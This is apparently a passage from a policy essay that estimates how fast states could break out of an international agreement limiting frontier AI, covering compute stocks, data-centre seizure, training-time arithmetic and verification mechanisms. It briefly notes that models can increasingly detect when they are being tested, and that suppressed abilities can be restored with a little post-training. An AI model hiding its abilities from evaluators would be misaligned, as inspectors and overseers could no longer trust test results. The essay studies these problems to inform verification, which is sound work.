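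Neither figure includes the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Lennart Heim, a specialist in compute policy, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can put its data centre in Malaysia, or rent one there, and use it remotely. This capacity is of little use to a state planning an open breakout, because the owner or its government can end the contract as soon as it learns of the breakout. It could be more useful in a secret breakout, for as long as the owner does not know what its customer is running.

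An adopter such as Estonia can therefore rent as much compute as its economy can use and gain almost no latency from it.

### Running a seized data centre

A host, by contrast, has chips within its reach, possibly many of them. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, so one gigawatt of similar equipment would include about 900,000, eleven times as many as Horinger has. If laboratories build on the scale Leicht described, a small country could soon house more AI compute than any one site in China.

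No government is known to have seized a large AI data centre and tried to run it, so any judgement about whether one could is partly a guess. The best comparison may be with Russia's seizure of foreign aircraft. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia kept about 400 airliners that foreign companies had leased to its airlines. The airlines went on flying them without support from Boeing or Airbus, partly by stripping some planes to repair others. But they already had crews and mechanics who knew the planes well, whereas a country hosting a data centre might have only technicians who replace faulty servers on instructions from abroad.

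Within minutes of a seizure, the owner would probably lock the system that assigns work to the machines, since its engineers can do this from another country. The host would then have to wipe the servers and set up its own cluster. This is a familiar job with Nvidia chips, because the basic software is free to download and engineers all over the world know how to use it. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would be much less useful to the host, because fewer people outside those companies have the experience to run them. Such chips are also common; Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. An owner that feared seizure could also set its servers to start only with software it had signed, which might make even Nvidia machines useless for a long time.

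Replacement parts are less of an obstacle than one might expect, at least for a single training run. Even if all 419 interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 run had destroyed a chip, which is far from what happened, the cluster would have lost less than 3% of its chips. A host could set aside a tenth of the machines as spares and keep training for months. Cooling pumps, transformers and network switches might cause more trouble, since the failure of one can stop thousands of chips at once.

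A country's ability to run a seized site would probably depend mainly on staff. The Emirates have engineers who trained the Falcon models and know how to manage a cluster and what to run on it. They could probably get much of an Nvidia site working again if the owner had not prepared for a seizure. Norway has fewer such engineers and would find it harder. Either country could try to keep the foreign company's local employees, but the most experienced engineers might well be abroad or leave.

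A seizure would also end the host's supply of new chips, and the seized chips would soon lose their relative value. At the end of 2025, a gigawatt equaled about half of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year, and after two more years at that rate the same gigawatt would equal only about 3%. But if an agreement froze the frontier, the seized chips could keep nearly all their strategic value until they wore out.

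## How long a breakout would take in four kinds of AI economy

According to premise 3, a state that has the right staff, chips and models can reach the frontier soon enough to matter. Testing this requires an estimate in months, as Sagan wanted for nuclear weapons. A breakout has several stages. The state assembles staff and chips, works out whatever methods it lacks, carries out the main training run and then post-trains the result. Roughly,

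breakout time = max(S, H) + M + C/(N × p × u) + P.

S is the time to assemble the staff and H is the time to get the chips working. The formula uses only the longer of S and H because a state can do both tasks at once, although they never overlap perfectly. M is the time spent on missing methods and P is the time spent on post-training. The fraction is the length of the main run, where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of chips, p is the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that speed the run achieves.

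### The main run

With p at 10¹⁵ and u at 40%, each chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. The rest is division:

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days | 4 years |
| 1.5 million | Half an hour | 19 days | 3 months |

The shortest times are theoretical, because each training step has to finish before the next one starts, and a small model can't make full use of a million chips.

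For a newcomer, 40% of full speed may be slightly too high an estimate. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in 57 days, its 2,048 chips had to average about a third of full speed.

The columns for 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP are a guess at the range of the largest current runs. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation in frontier runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the seventeen months since Grok 4's release in July 2025, but Grok 4 was unusually large for its time, so the true figure is probably lower.

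A cluster of 100,000 chips is no longer enough to compete at the frontier. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth starting, because a developer who waits for better chips and methods gets a better result. The 10²⁷ run would take such a cluster 290 days, slightly over that limit. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, though its comparison with Horinger implies closer to 1.2 million. Colossus 2 could do the same run in three or four weeks.

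Matching the leader's computation does not guarantee matching its model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was not rated markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods. A state that seized many chips could also end up with a model little better than smaller ones.

### What newcomers have managed

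Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and recruited many of its first researchers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Grok 3, its first model close to the frontier, came out 23 months later. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) cites an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its training. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus site to early September 2024. At 40% of full speed, those chips would have needed 116 days, until the end of December. Musk announced in early January that pretraining was complete, close to the date the formula gives. Post-training then took about six weeks. Pretraining and post-training together took less than six of the 23 months, and xAI spent the rest hiring, building and training smaller models.

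DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, about a year and a half after its founding in 2023, but it had a head start. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, already owned about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and employed people who could run them. V3 also took less than a hundredth of the computation that Grok 3 did.

South Korea offers the best comparison with a state project. In June 2025, its government announced a tournament to produce a model that Korean organisations could train and run without a foreign laboratory. In the first round, described in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the government chose five teams in August, rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents for three of them and spent about $45 million on data. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, though only Upstage accepted. The budget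 for the whole tournament was about $350 million.

Some of the teams were fast. SK Telecom (2025) unveiled a model with 519 billion parameters on 28 December, less than five months after its selection. But the company had been pretraining language models since before ChatGPT was released, so its speed is little evidence of how fast a country starting with nothing could be.

Motif Technologies started with less. It spun out of a Korean software company in February 2025, and by November it had trained a model with 12.7 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens, according to the *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025). It joined the tournament in February 2026 and had a far larger model, Motif 3, ready that summer. Motif 3 uses only 13.2 billion of its 314 billion parameters for each token. Pretraining it on 12.5 trillion tokens took about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the limit on new training runs in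 the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

Motif's run can't have needed much computing time. The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reports that the state had been supplying 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips, apparently to each team. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so 768 of them could have finished the run in under three weeks.

*Motif 3* (2026), the company's technical report, suggests how the team spent some of the other months. The team borrowed several published methods, and two caused trouble. One, a way of passing information between layers, made some of the model's internal values grow with depth, so the team gradually halved a multiplier during training. The other, a rule for restraining the model's attention scores, kept shrinking certain shared parameters towards zero in preliminary experiments, so the team had to work out a different rule. It also tested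 several design choices on models with about 10 billion parameters. A state could download the same papers and still need months for such repairs, although Motif has released examples of its training code, which should help the next newcomer.

Motif 3 scored 47 on a composite index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the other three Korean models scored 37, 35 and 31. The leading American models scored between 61 and 63, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). The tournament's original goal was 95% of the leaders' performance, which would have required more than 57 points. Although Motif had the highest score of the four Korean entrants, the judges eliminated it, mainly because users found its model less convenient.

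The government has since decided that it needs a different approach to reach the frontier. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the government will invest 4.7 trillion won, mostly in 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, and that companies will have to match the money. Each chip can perhaps do the work of four to nine H100s, depending on numerical precision, so all 10,000 would need between eleven months and two years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The project's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models, so even this project may fall short of the frontier.

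All these newcomers bought or rented chips and hired people openly, as South Korea still can. In November 2026, its science minister said that Nvidia had confirmed plans to supply up to 260,000 chips (*Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation*, The Korea Times, 2026). A state known to be breaking an agreement would probably lose its chip supplier at once, along with some of its foreign staff.

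However, the Korean teams had to train everything from scratch, and the government disqualified one of them, Naver, for using image and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen models. A state in breakout would use anything it could download. It could also order its companies to pool their chips, which South Korea did not do in its tournament.

### Building the data centre

A state without a large cluster has to build one. xAI set up the first Colossus in an empty Memphis factory in 122 days, which is the record. Berg and Ho write that people in the industry would usually consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* takes xAI's roughly four months as the fastest completed build and 12 months as the fastest planned for a gigawatt site. Among the large sites that Epoch AI tracks, getting from the start of construction to a gigawatt typically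 takes about two years, with a range of 1 to 3.6 years, including forecasts.

The 12-month figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while comparable clusters took around 15 months. Epoch AI's records show 560,000 H100-equivalents there in April 2026, about 14 months into the project. That many chips would need roughly 0.6 gigawatts at the ratio of chips to power at OpenAI's sites, so the plan probably slipped.

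A state could also build a smaller cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which by the same ratio would need about 110 megawatts. It might build this in six months if it already had the chips, a suitable building and a grid connection, but few states attempting a breakout would have all three.

### Estimates for the four economies

The ranges below are in months and are judgements based on these cases. In every row but the last, the target is a frontier that has stopped at a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The ranges are for an open breakout, because secrecy would slow nearly every stage.

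| Economy | Staff and chips | Missing methods | Main run | Post-training | Total | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 12–36 | 6–12 | 10, on 100,000 chips | 2–4 | 30–62 | Getting chips and staff |
| Adapter | 6–24 | 4–9 | 10, on 100,000 chips | 2–3 | 22–46 | Getting chips |
| Host | 3–9 | 4–12 | 4, on 250,000 chips | 2–4 | 13–29 | Working out methods with few experts |
| Builder that trails the leader | 1–2 | 1–4 | 3, on 350,000 chips | 1–3 | 6–12 | The run, if the target is larger |
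| Builder in the lead, for its next model | 0–1 | 1–4 | 1–4, on 6 million chips | 1–3 | 3–12 | Test runs |

The figures for the adopter and the adapter apply only if someone will still sell them chips. If nobody will, they may never achieve a breakout.

For an adopter such as Estonia, 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $3–7 billion at the price South Korea has budgeted, or about a tenth of annual economic output. The chips would use about an eighth as much electricity as the whole country does now. Estonia would also have to recruit a team from abroad for a project that other governments were trying to stop. It could not count on foreign models to do the research instead. Kan and colleagues note that the US government has already temporarily banned one of the best American models.

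An adapter such as Singapore would have to buy most of its chips, and its team would have to learn about large runs by working up through smaller ones, as Motif did. An adapter is harder to judge because it can do much of this before deciding whether to break out. Hiring researchers and buying chips are ordinary commercial activities, and an agreement might permit both. If all 260,000 chips planned for South Korea are roughly as fast as a B200, they would amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. In one well-connected cluster, they could do 10²⁷ FLOP in seven weeks. The country's breakout time would then be closer to a builder's, although the plan spreads the chips among several companies and the government.

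For hosts, Epoch AI's records, which include forecasts, give these figures for sites in four countries:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 280,000 in April 2026 | 3.4 months |
| OpenAI Stargate UAE | 250,000 planned for December 2026 | 4 months |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 in May 2026 | 11 months |
| Sines, Portugal | 32,000 in April 2026 | 2.5 years |

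Epoch AI expects the Emirati site to reach 2 million by the start of 2028, enough to finish the same run in about two weeks. It lists the Emirati company G42 as the site's owner and OpenAI as its user, so the Emirates might not have to seize anything from a foreign owner, but they would have to end OpenAI's use of the chips. Having this site and the engineers who trained the Falcon models puts the Emirates near the lower end of the host's range. A host without such engineers would need longer than an adapter to work out missing methods, and its chips would sit partly idle in the meantime. If the owner had locked the servers, a breakout might take longer than even the upper end of the range.

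For a builder in the lead, breakout means training the next model. If the next model takes five times as much computation as the current one, it will need between 5 × 10²⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The five largest American laboratories used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the government could put all of those chips to work on one training run, the run would take between three weeks and four months. This assumes better links between sites than any company is known to have, but the stock of chips has also grown since then.

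Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that merging American companies' compute would give a national project four to five times as much compute as the largest existing project. They thought that with spending on the scale of the Apollo programme, it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. Their main technical reservation is that more chips cannot speed up some of the work much. Developers scale up through a series of experiments and trial runs, each depending on the results of the last. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed many more people than expected. AI agents that choose experiments well could shorten this stage considerably.

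China is a builder with fewer chips. If it had about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, it had between 1.2 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The table assumes it commits a quarter of them. If the frontier is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead, the main run alone would take nearly 14 months. China could shorten the run by committing more chips, but its other chips are scattered, and many are slower or harder to program. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which is close to the lower end of the range of breakout times for China.

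### If the frontier stops, moves or is lower

These totals would change over the life of an agreement. If the frontier has stopped, the main run gets shorter every year. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and occupied a large cluster for about three months. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by the end of 2025 the largest site could do that much computation more than 20 times a month.

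Better methods would also shorten a breakout. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, with a range from two to six. At the central rate, an adopter that waited three years before breaking out would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁷, and the same 100,000 chips could finish the run in 11 days instead of 290. Progress would probably be slower under an agreement that also restricted research.

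If leaders outside the agreement keep scaling up fivefold a year, their largest training run would grow 125-fold over the same three years, from 10²⁷ to more than 10²⁹ FLOP. A run that size would take 100,000 chips at least a century. Adopters and adapters could then not realistically break out unless they spent on something like the leaders' scale. A host might produce one model roughly as good as the leaders' models were when it seized the chips, and then fall further behind. China could probably stay within a year or so of the United States, as it does now, if it kept adding chips fast enough.

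South Korea has already had this experience. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, quoted in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), recalls that the tournament was meant to develop a frontier model, but that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The teams had been working for only about a year when the government concluded that the original goal was out of reach.

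A "good enough" model of the kind Ward-Jackson and McBride want for Europe is a much easier target, even for a state that trains its own instead of downloading one. At around 10²⁴ FLOP, the main training run would take three days on 10,000 chips, so nearly all the time would go into other work. A builder could do it in a few weeks with a method it had used before. Motif's record suggests that an adapter with a capable team would need about six months. A host might take six to twelve months, mostly to recruit people and get the servers working. An adopter might take a year or two.

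Private companies are already training large models on their own. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The error never jumped suddenly during training, which suggests that training at this scale has become fairly routine. Kan and colleagues similarly conclude from South Korea's experience that training a decent model from scratch may be cheaper than most people think.

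## Where an agreement can draw the line between permitted and forbidden work

A builder such as the United States or China could probably break out within about a year, so for builders the argument now depends on premise 4, that no rule can spare the civilian economy and also remove the inputs or make breakout safely slow. Any rule that spares the civilian economy must draw a line between permitted and forbidden work, and inspectors must be able to tell which side a state is on.

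### Why AI looks like a bad case for arms control

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes the success or failure of arms control largely to two features of a technology. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Distinguishability also depends on whether the two versions have separate production lines, where states deploy them, and how fast a state can convert one into the other. When the two look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating.

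The other feature is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration determines what else inspectors will learn inside a facility. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only those about nuclear technology, because a nuclear plant contains little else of interest. Inspectors in a drone factory might learn about many products and weapons that the agreement does not cover.

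Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". States need intrusive inspections to detect cheating on technologies in this zone, but those inspections would reveal more than states can safely disclose. Of the 24 weapons technologies they studied, five have been in the dead zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. The only agreement they found in this group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviet Union kept asking to include the US Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The United States refused, but had no good way to show that the shuttle was harmless.

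Uranium enrichment is also hard to classify from the outside, but few other activities depend on it, so states could tolerate inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will be both hard to classify, because any difference between a military system and a civilian one will be buried in its code, and used everywhere, which is the worst combination for arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same two variables and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. Such a rule would not limit latency, and they admit that other states could respond only after the damage was done.

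Their prediction is less certain for AI than for drones. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI mostly does, so their evidence doesn't cover AI. The theory also concerns only the line between military and civilian use, and an agreement can draw its line elsewhere.

The history of rockets shows that states can also make a technology easier to inspect. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, partly because Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space launchers had become larger and still stood on open pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles. They had separated the two kinds of rocket for military and engineering reasons, but an AI agreement could require a similar separation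 to make inspection easier.

### Purpose

An agreement could permit civilian AI and forbid some or all military AI. But a bank and an army may run the same model. To learn what each copy was for, an inspector would have to read the surrounding software or the users' requests, which few armies would allow.

Vaynman and Volpe have since proposed a way around the problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The leading AI states and companies would form a cartel that keeps military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put cryptographic marks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, and require them to explain their decisions in ways that civilian systems need not. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments are large customers and could refuse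 to buy from non-members.

The cartel might make AI-equipped weapons easier to count, but it would do little to reduce latency. A government that wanted a secret military system would leave off the mark, and auditors would again have to search civilian code. Vaynman and Volpe themselves expect that armed forces could convert some civilian AI systems to military use in hours. Civilian companies could also keep training larger models without limit, so a state that fully obeyed the rules might already be at the frontier.

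They also assume that nobody could gain a massive advantage over rivals by being first to build AI that matches people at most valuable work. They accept that if this is wrong, the temptation to cheat could be too strong for any agreement. States that negotiate a limit on frontier models would probably do so because they feared such an advantage, which makes the cartel least suitable in the cases where latency matters most.

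### The size of the training run

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 mostly ignores who uses a model and for what. Its main line is the amount of computation that goes into training:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports the run beforehand and uses only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing |
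| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exemption |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The exemptions could cover self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. A commercial AI industry could continue everything else it does with existing models, as long as the chips are monitored.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit training computation instead, which is easy to define and count in advance. They set the limit at 10²⁴ operations because they expected models trained at that scale with 2025 methods to be safe, and it left some room for better methods to get more capability from the same computation.

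The limit is strict enough that DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, exceeds it fourfold, and between 50 and 100 models were above it by mid-2025. Their owners could keep using them, and anyone could adapt R1 within the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so at six operations per parameter, that limit allows further training on about 450 billion tokens. This is ample for a company that wants a model to learn its products or a new language, but very little for a frontier laboratory, because 10²³ FLOP is only a ten-thousandth of the computation in a 10²⁷ FLOP model.

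The draft defines training to include reinforcement learning but leaves unclear whether the computation used to generate the model's attempts counts toward the total. This loophole could let a developer report a much smaller training run by counting only the computation used to update the parameters.

An inspector at a declared run would see the training code, the data, an estimate of the total computation and, on request, saved copies of the model. To find undeclared runs, inspectors would track the chips. Every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Its owner's government would update a register of chips every 90 days, and nobody could move chips without two weeks' notice.

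The figure of sixteen is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Running at half of full speed in eight-bit arithmetic, the chips would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. (The earlier estimate of five years used slower, sixteen-bit arithmetic.) The draft also caps an unmonitored group's memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount sixteen H100s have. At sixteen bytes per parameter, that limits training to models of 80 billion parameters, or fewer once the chips also store intermediate results.

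A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies can find a site with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. To find sites near the limit, inspectors would depend on sales records, reporting laws and informants.

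In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this line improves distinguishability, because a very large training run needs a very large building full of chips. It does less to address integration, because a company that used sixteen H100s for a week would come under monitoring and have to show all its training data to the technical body's staff. To limit what this exposes, the draft would let inspectors look at data only under supervision, bar them from taking storage devices away, and allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. A hospital or defence contractor might still give up a project rather than share its data.

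The line also leaves a lot of latency, because the cap limits how far a compliant state has come but not how fast its chips would let it go further. In theory, a site the size of Colossus 2 could pass the cap within half an hour of a breakout, even if its owner had spent the previous ten years using the chips only to run customer service. Existing frontier models would also still be available to help.

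The cap hardly restricts what countries further behind do now, since an adapter would mostly work below it. The number of chips an adapter may buy matters more. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues favours approving chip sales between members, so a member could grow its civilian data centres and its latency together. They anticipated this, and their draft lets the agreement's governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

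### The type of computation

A stricter agreement could let data centres run finished models but stop them from training new ones. Because the same chips do both jobs, the difference would have to come from how engineers connect and configure them. The draft would allow the technical body to limit the links between chips, the speed of their arithmetic or memory, and their numerical precision. Limits on precision would mainly help separate AI from other work, such as scientific simulation.

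The links between chips are the most promising thing for an agreement to restrict. Suppose a data centre has groups of chips with fast links inside each group but a connection of only 25 gigabits a second to the rest, the speed above which the draft counts separate machines as one cluster. The corrections from each training step of Llama 3.1, at 810 gigabytes, would take more than four minutes to cross that connection. Each step needed only about six seconds of computing in Meta's cluster, so the chips would be idle about 98% of the time. Customers would hardly notice the restriction, since a token of text takes up about four bytes and the same connection could carry hundreds of millions of tokens a second.

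Each group still has to be large enough to serve a big model, which limits what slow connections can prevent. A 72-chip Nvidia rack has the processing power of about 160 H100s. Working alone at 40% of full speed, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, and no restriction on its outside connection would stop it. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 500 years. Slow connections therefore work well against frontier-sized runs but poorly against runs slightly over the draft's limit.

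The defence also depends on training methods staying as they are. If each group trained its own copy of the model and exchanged changes only once every 500 steps, it would wait four minutes after every 50 minutes of computing, which is tolerable. Public projects such as Covenant-72B already train models in roughly this way. The draft therefore restricts research into distributed training, which means this line depends partly on a restriction on research topics.

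Slowing the arithmetic would hurt civilian users more. The earlier figures for Llama 3.1 imply that a server with eight H100s can answer about 150 users at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. If a limit cut the arithmetic speed to a tenth, that number would fall to about 15, and a company that was serving 150 users per server would need up to ten times as many servers. Reading a long document, which is mostly arithmetic, would take up to ten times as long. Until somebody removed the limit, a forbidden training run on the same chips would also take ten times as long.

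Companies that adapt models would also face burdens. A bank that fine-tunes a large model on its own records would have to queue for one of the remaining training sites and share its data there. Some owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into a monitored facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be very burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. But if inspectors could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

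Inspectors can look at cables, which is a great advantage over reading code. They could also measure power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the declared result. A state that broke the agreement would need to replace the network, and people on the site would see this. Replacing it might not take long. xAI set up its first Colossus site, including the network, in 122 days, so a builder with the switches and cables already in a warehouse could probably refit a large site in one to four months. If it had to buy them from countries that were trying to stop it, the refit could take much longer.

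Inference has become harder to treat as harmless. Scher and colleagues judged that just running the models of August 2025 would not obviously do much to help create superintelligence. They warned that checking the content of inference would be much harder than checking whether someone was training a new model. OpenAI's agents have since completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. A site with slow cables could run such agents all day, or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, while appearing to an inspector to be serving customers.

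### The topic of research

Limits on hardware become weaker as methods improve, so the draft also restricts research into distributed training, better ways to train general-purpose models, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. It permits and encourages work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for specific tasks.

Many companies would do both permitted and forbidden work. Scher and colleagues include among the forbidden work methods that make inference more efficient, which every company that serves models wants. Some of these methods, such as mixture of experts, also make training cheaper, so a regulator could not easily permit one benefit without the other. Chip companies would lose more, since a ban on more efficient designs would forbid much of what they sell every year.

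*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, the catalogue that Scher published in June 2026, collects 28 mechanisms that might help governments enforce such restrictions:

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | A limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations | A small project leaves few traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Staff may work elsewhere |
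| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, monitoring of requests to models | Covers no hidden chips |
| Spread of AI know-how | 3 | Keeping research-capable models, methods and data from spreading | Too late for a state that has them |

Five of the 28 entries in the catalogue do not verify anything in the usual sense. They include educating researchers about the rules and having national leaders declare that violations are serious. The catalogue rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the best ways to find secret projects. It cites the US securities regulator as a model for rewarding informants. The regulator pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010.

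One of the checks on chips complements the cap on training. In the monitored band from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would read the training code and compare it with a list of approved methods. A company that had secretly invented a better method could not use it there without revealing it, and would have to rely on any chips it had hidden.

Small experiments are a bigger problem. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, and the catalogue describes clusters of that size as effectively undetectable. Its argument is that a legal ban would still deter such experiments, because most researchers and investors avoid crimes. Scher roughly guesses that prohibition would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative and dependent on how credible the enforcement is.

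If the guess is right, a ban would greatly slow the improvement of methods, so breakout time would fall much more slowly from year to year. But even 1–10% of the effort of about 5,000 technical staff equals the work of 50 to 500 people, which may be enough for a frontier project. The guess is also weak evidence about a secret state programme, because the government would protect its members. AI agents might replace the people who quit. A topic ban would also leave a builder with every method it already had.

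The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy institute, has made a much milder proposal. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move staff and compute either to diffusion, meaning inference and new applications for customers, or to research that makes AI safer or society more resilient.

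A limit on the chips a company may use for automated research would be much better for the civilian economy than a ban, since customers would get more of the available compute. An auditor would check how the company divided its chips between automated research and other work. But the company could reassign chips to research, perhaps within a day, and revenue from the wider use of AI would meanwhile pay for more chips. Residual latency might therefore grow even if every company obeyed the rule.

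That limits the proposal's use as a treaty, which is not its main purpose. The institute also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, and accepts that paced research might still improve AI much faster than today. If governments wanted the shift to be harder to reverse, they could require the chips to be moved to sites with slow connections. Customers would still get most of the benefit, and there would be at least some delay before a breakout.

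### The capability of the model

The remaining option is to forbid what people fear. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. In November, the American magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use.

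The objection applies to traits in general, because models have them to a degree. Suppose a law forbade AI that can carry out AI research. OpenAI's agents succeed at most of the training-run checks that staff give them but fail at most tasks that involve writing code to serve models. A strict reading would ban them, along with many ordinary coding assistants, and a lenient one might permit a system that could do nearly everything. Wherever lawmakers set the threshold, they need a test that gives the same result whether a company or its rivals apply it.

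*Verifying Restrictions* gives an example of such a test. An agreement could require that code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, and that the finished model score below some level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could check the data and run the tests. But a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because current models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a user may later find a better way to elicit the ability. The catalogue acknowledges that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and would treat surprising scores only as a reason to investigate. The 5% rule would also hurt coding assistants, which are among the industry's most popular products.

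Scher and colleagues face the same problem, because they define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for safely. Their draft avoids the need to test for this trait by regulating computation in practice. Under a legal presumption, any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

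A line based only on capability would leave more latency than the cap on training does. Companies could own the largest clusters and gain experience with the largest runs, as long as each finished model passed the test. They could train a model that was nearly over the line and suppress the forbidden ability. Current methods of making models forget or refuse things are not robust, so a state might restore the ability with a little post-training. Most of the work of building a forbidden model would already be done, just as most of the work of producing weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it is enriched to 60%.

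### What the draft achieves as a whole

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines limits on training, chips and research with some testing of models, so it affects L(K) more than any single line would. The estimate for a builder in the lead was 3–12 months, including up to a month to assemble staff and chips. If all the builder's large sites had slow connections and a refit took one to four months, the estimate would rise to roughly 4–15 months. After several years, the research ban might add a few more months because teams would have dispersed. For a host, the refit might add nothing, because engineers could replace the cables while the government was still recruiting people who knew how to train a model.

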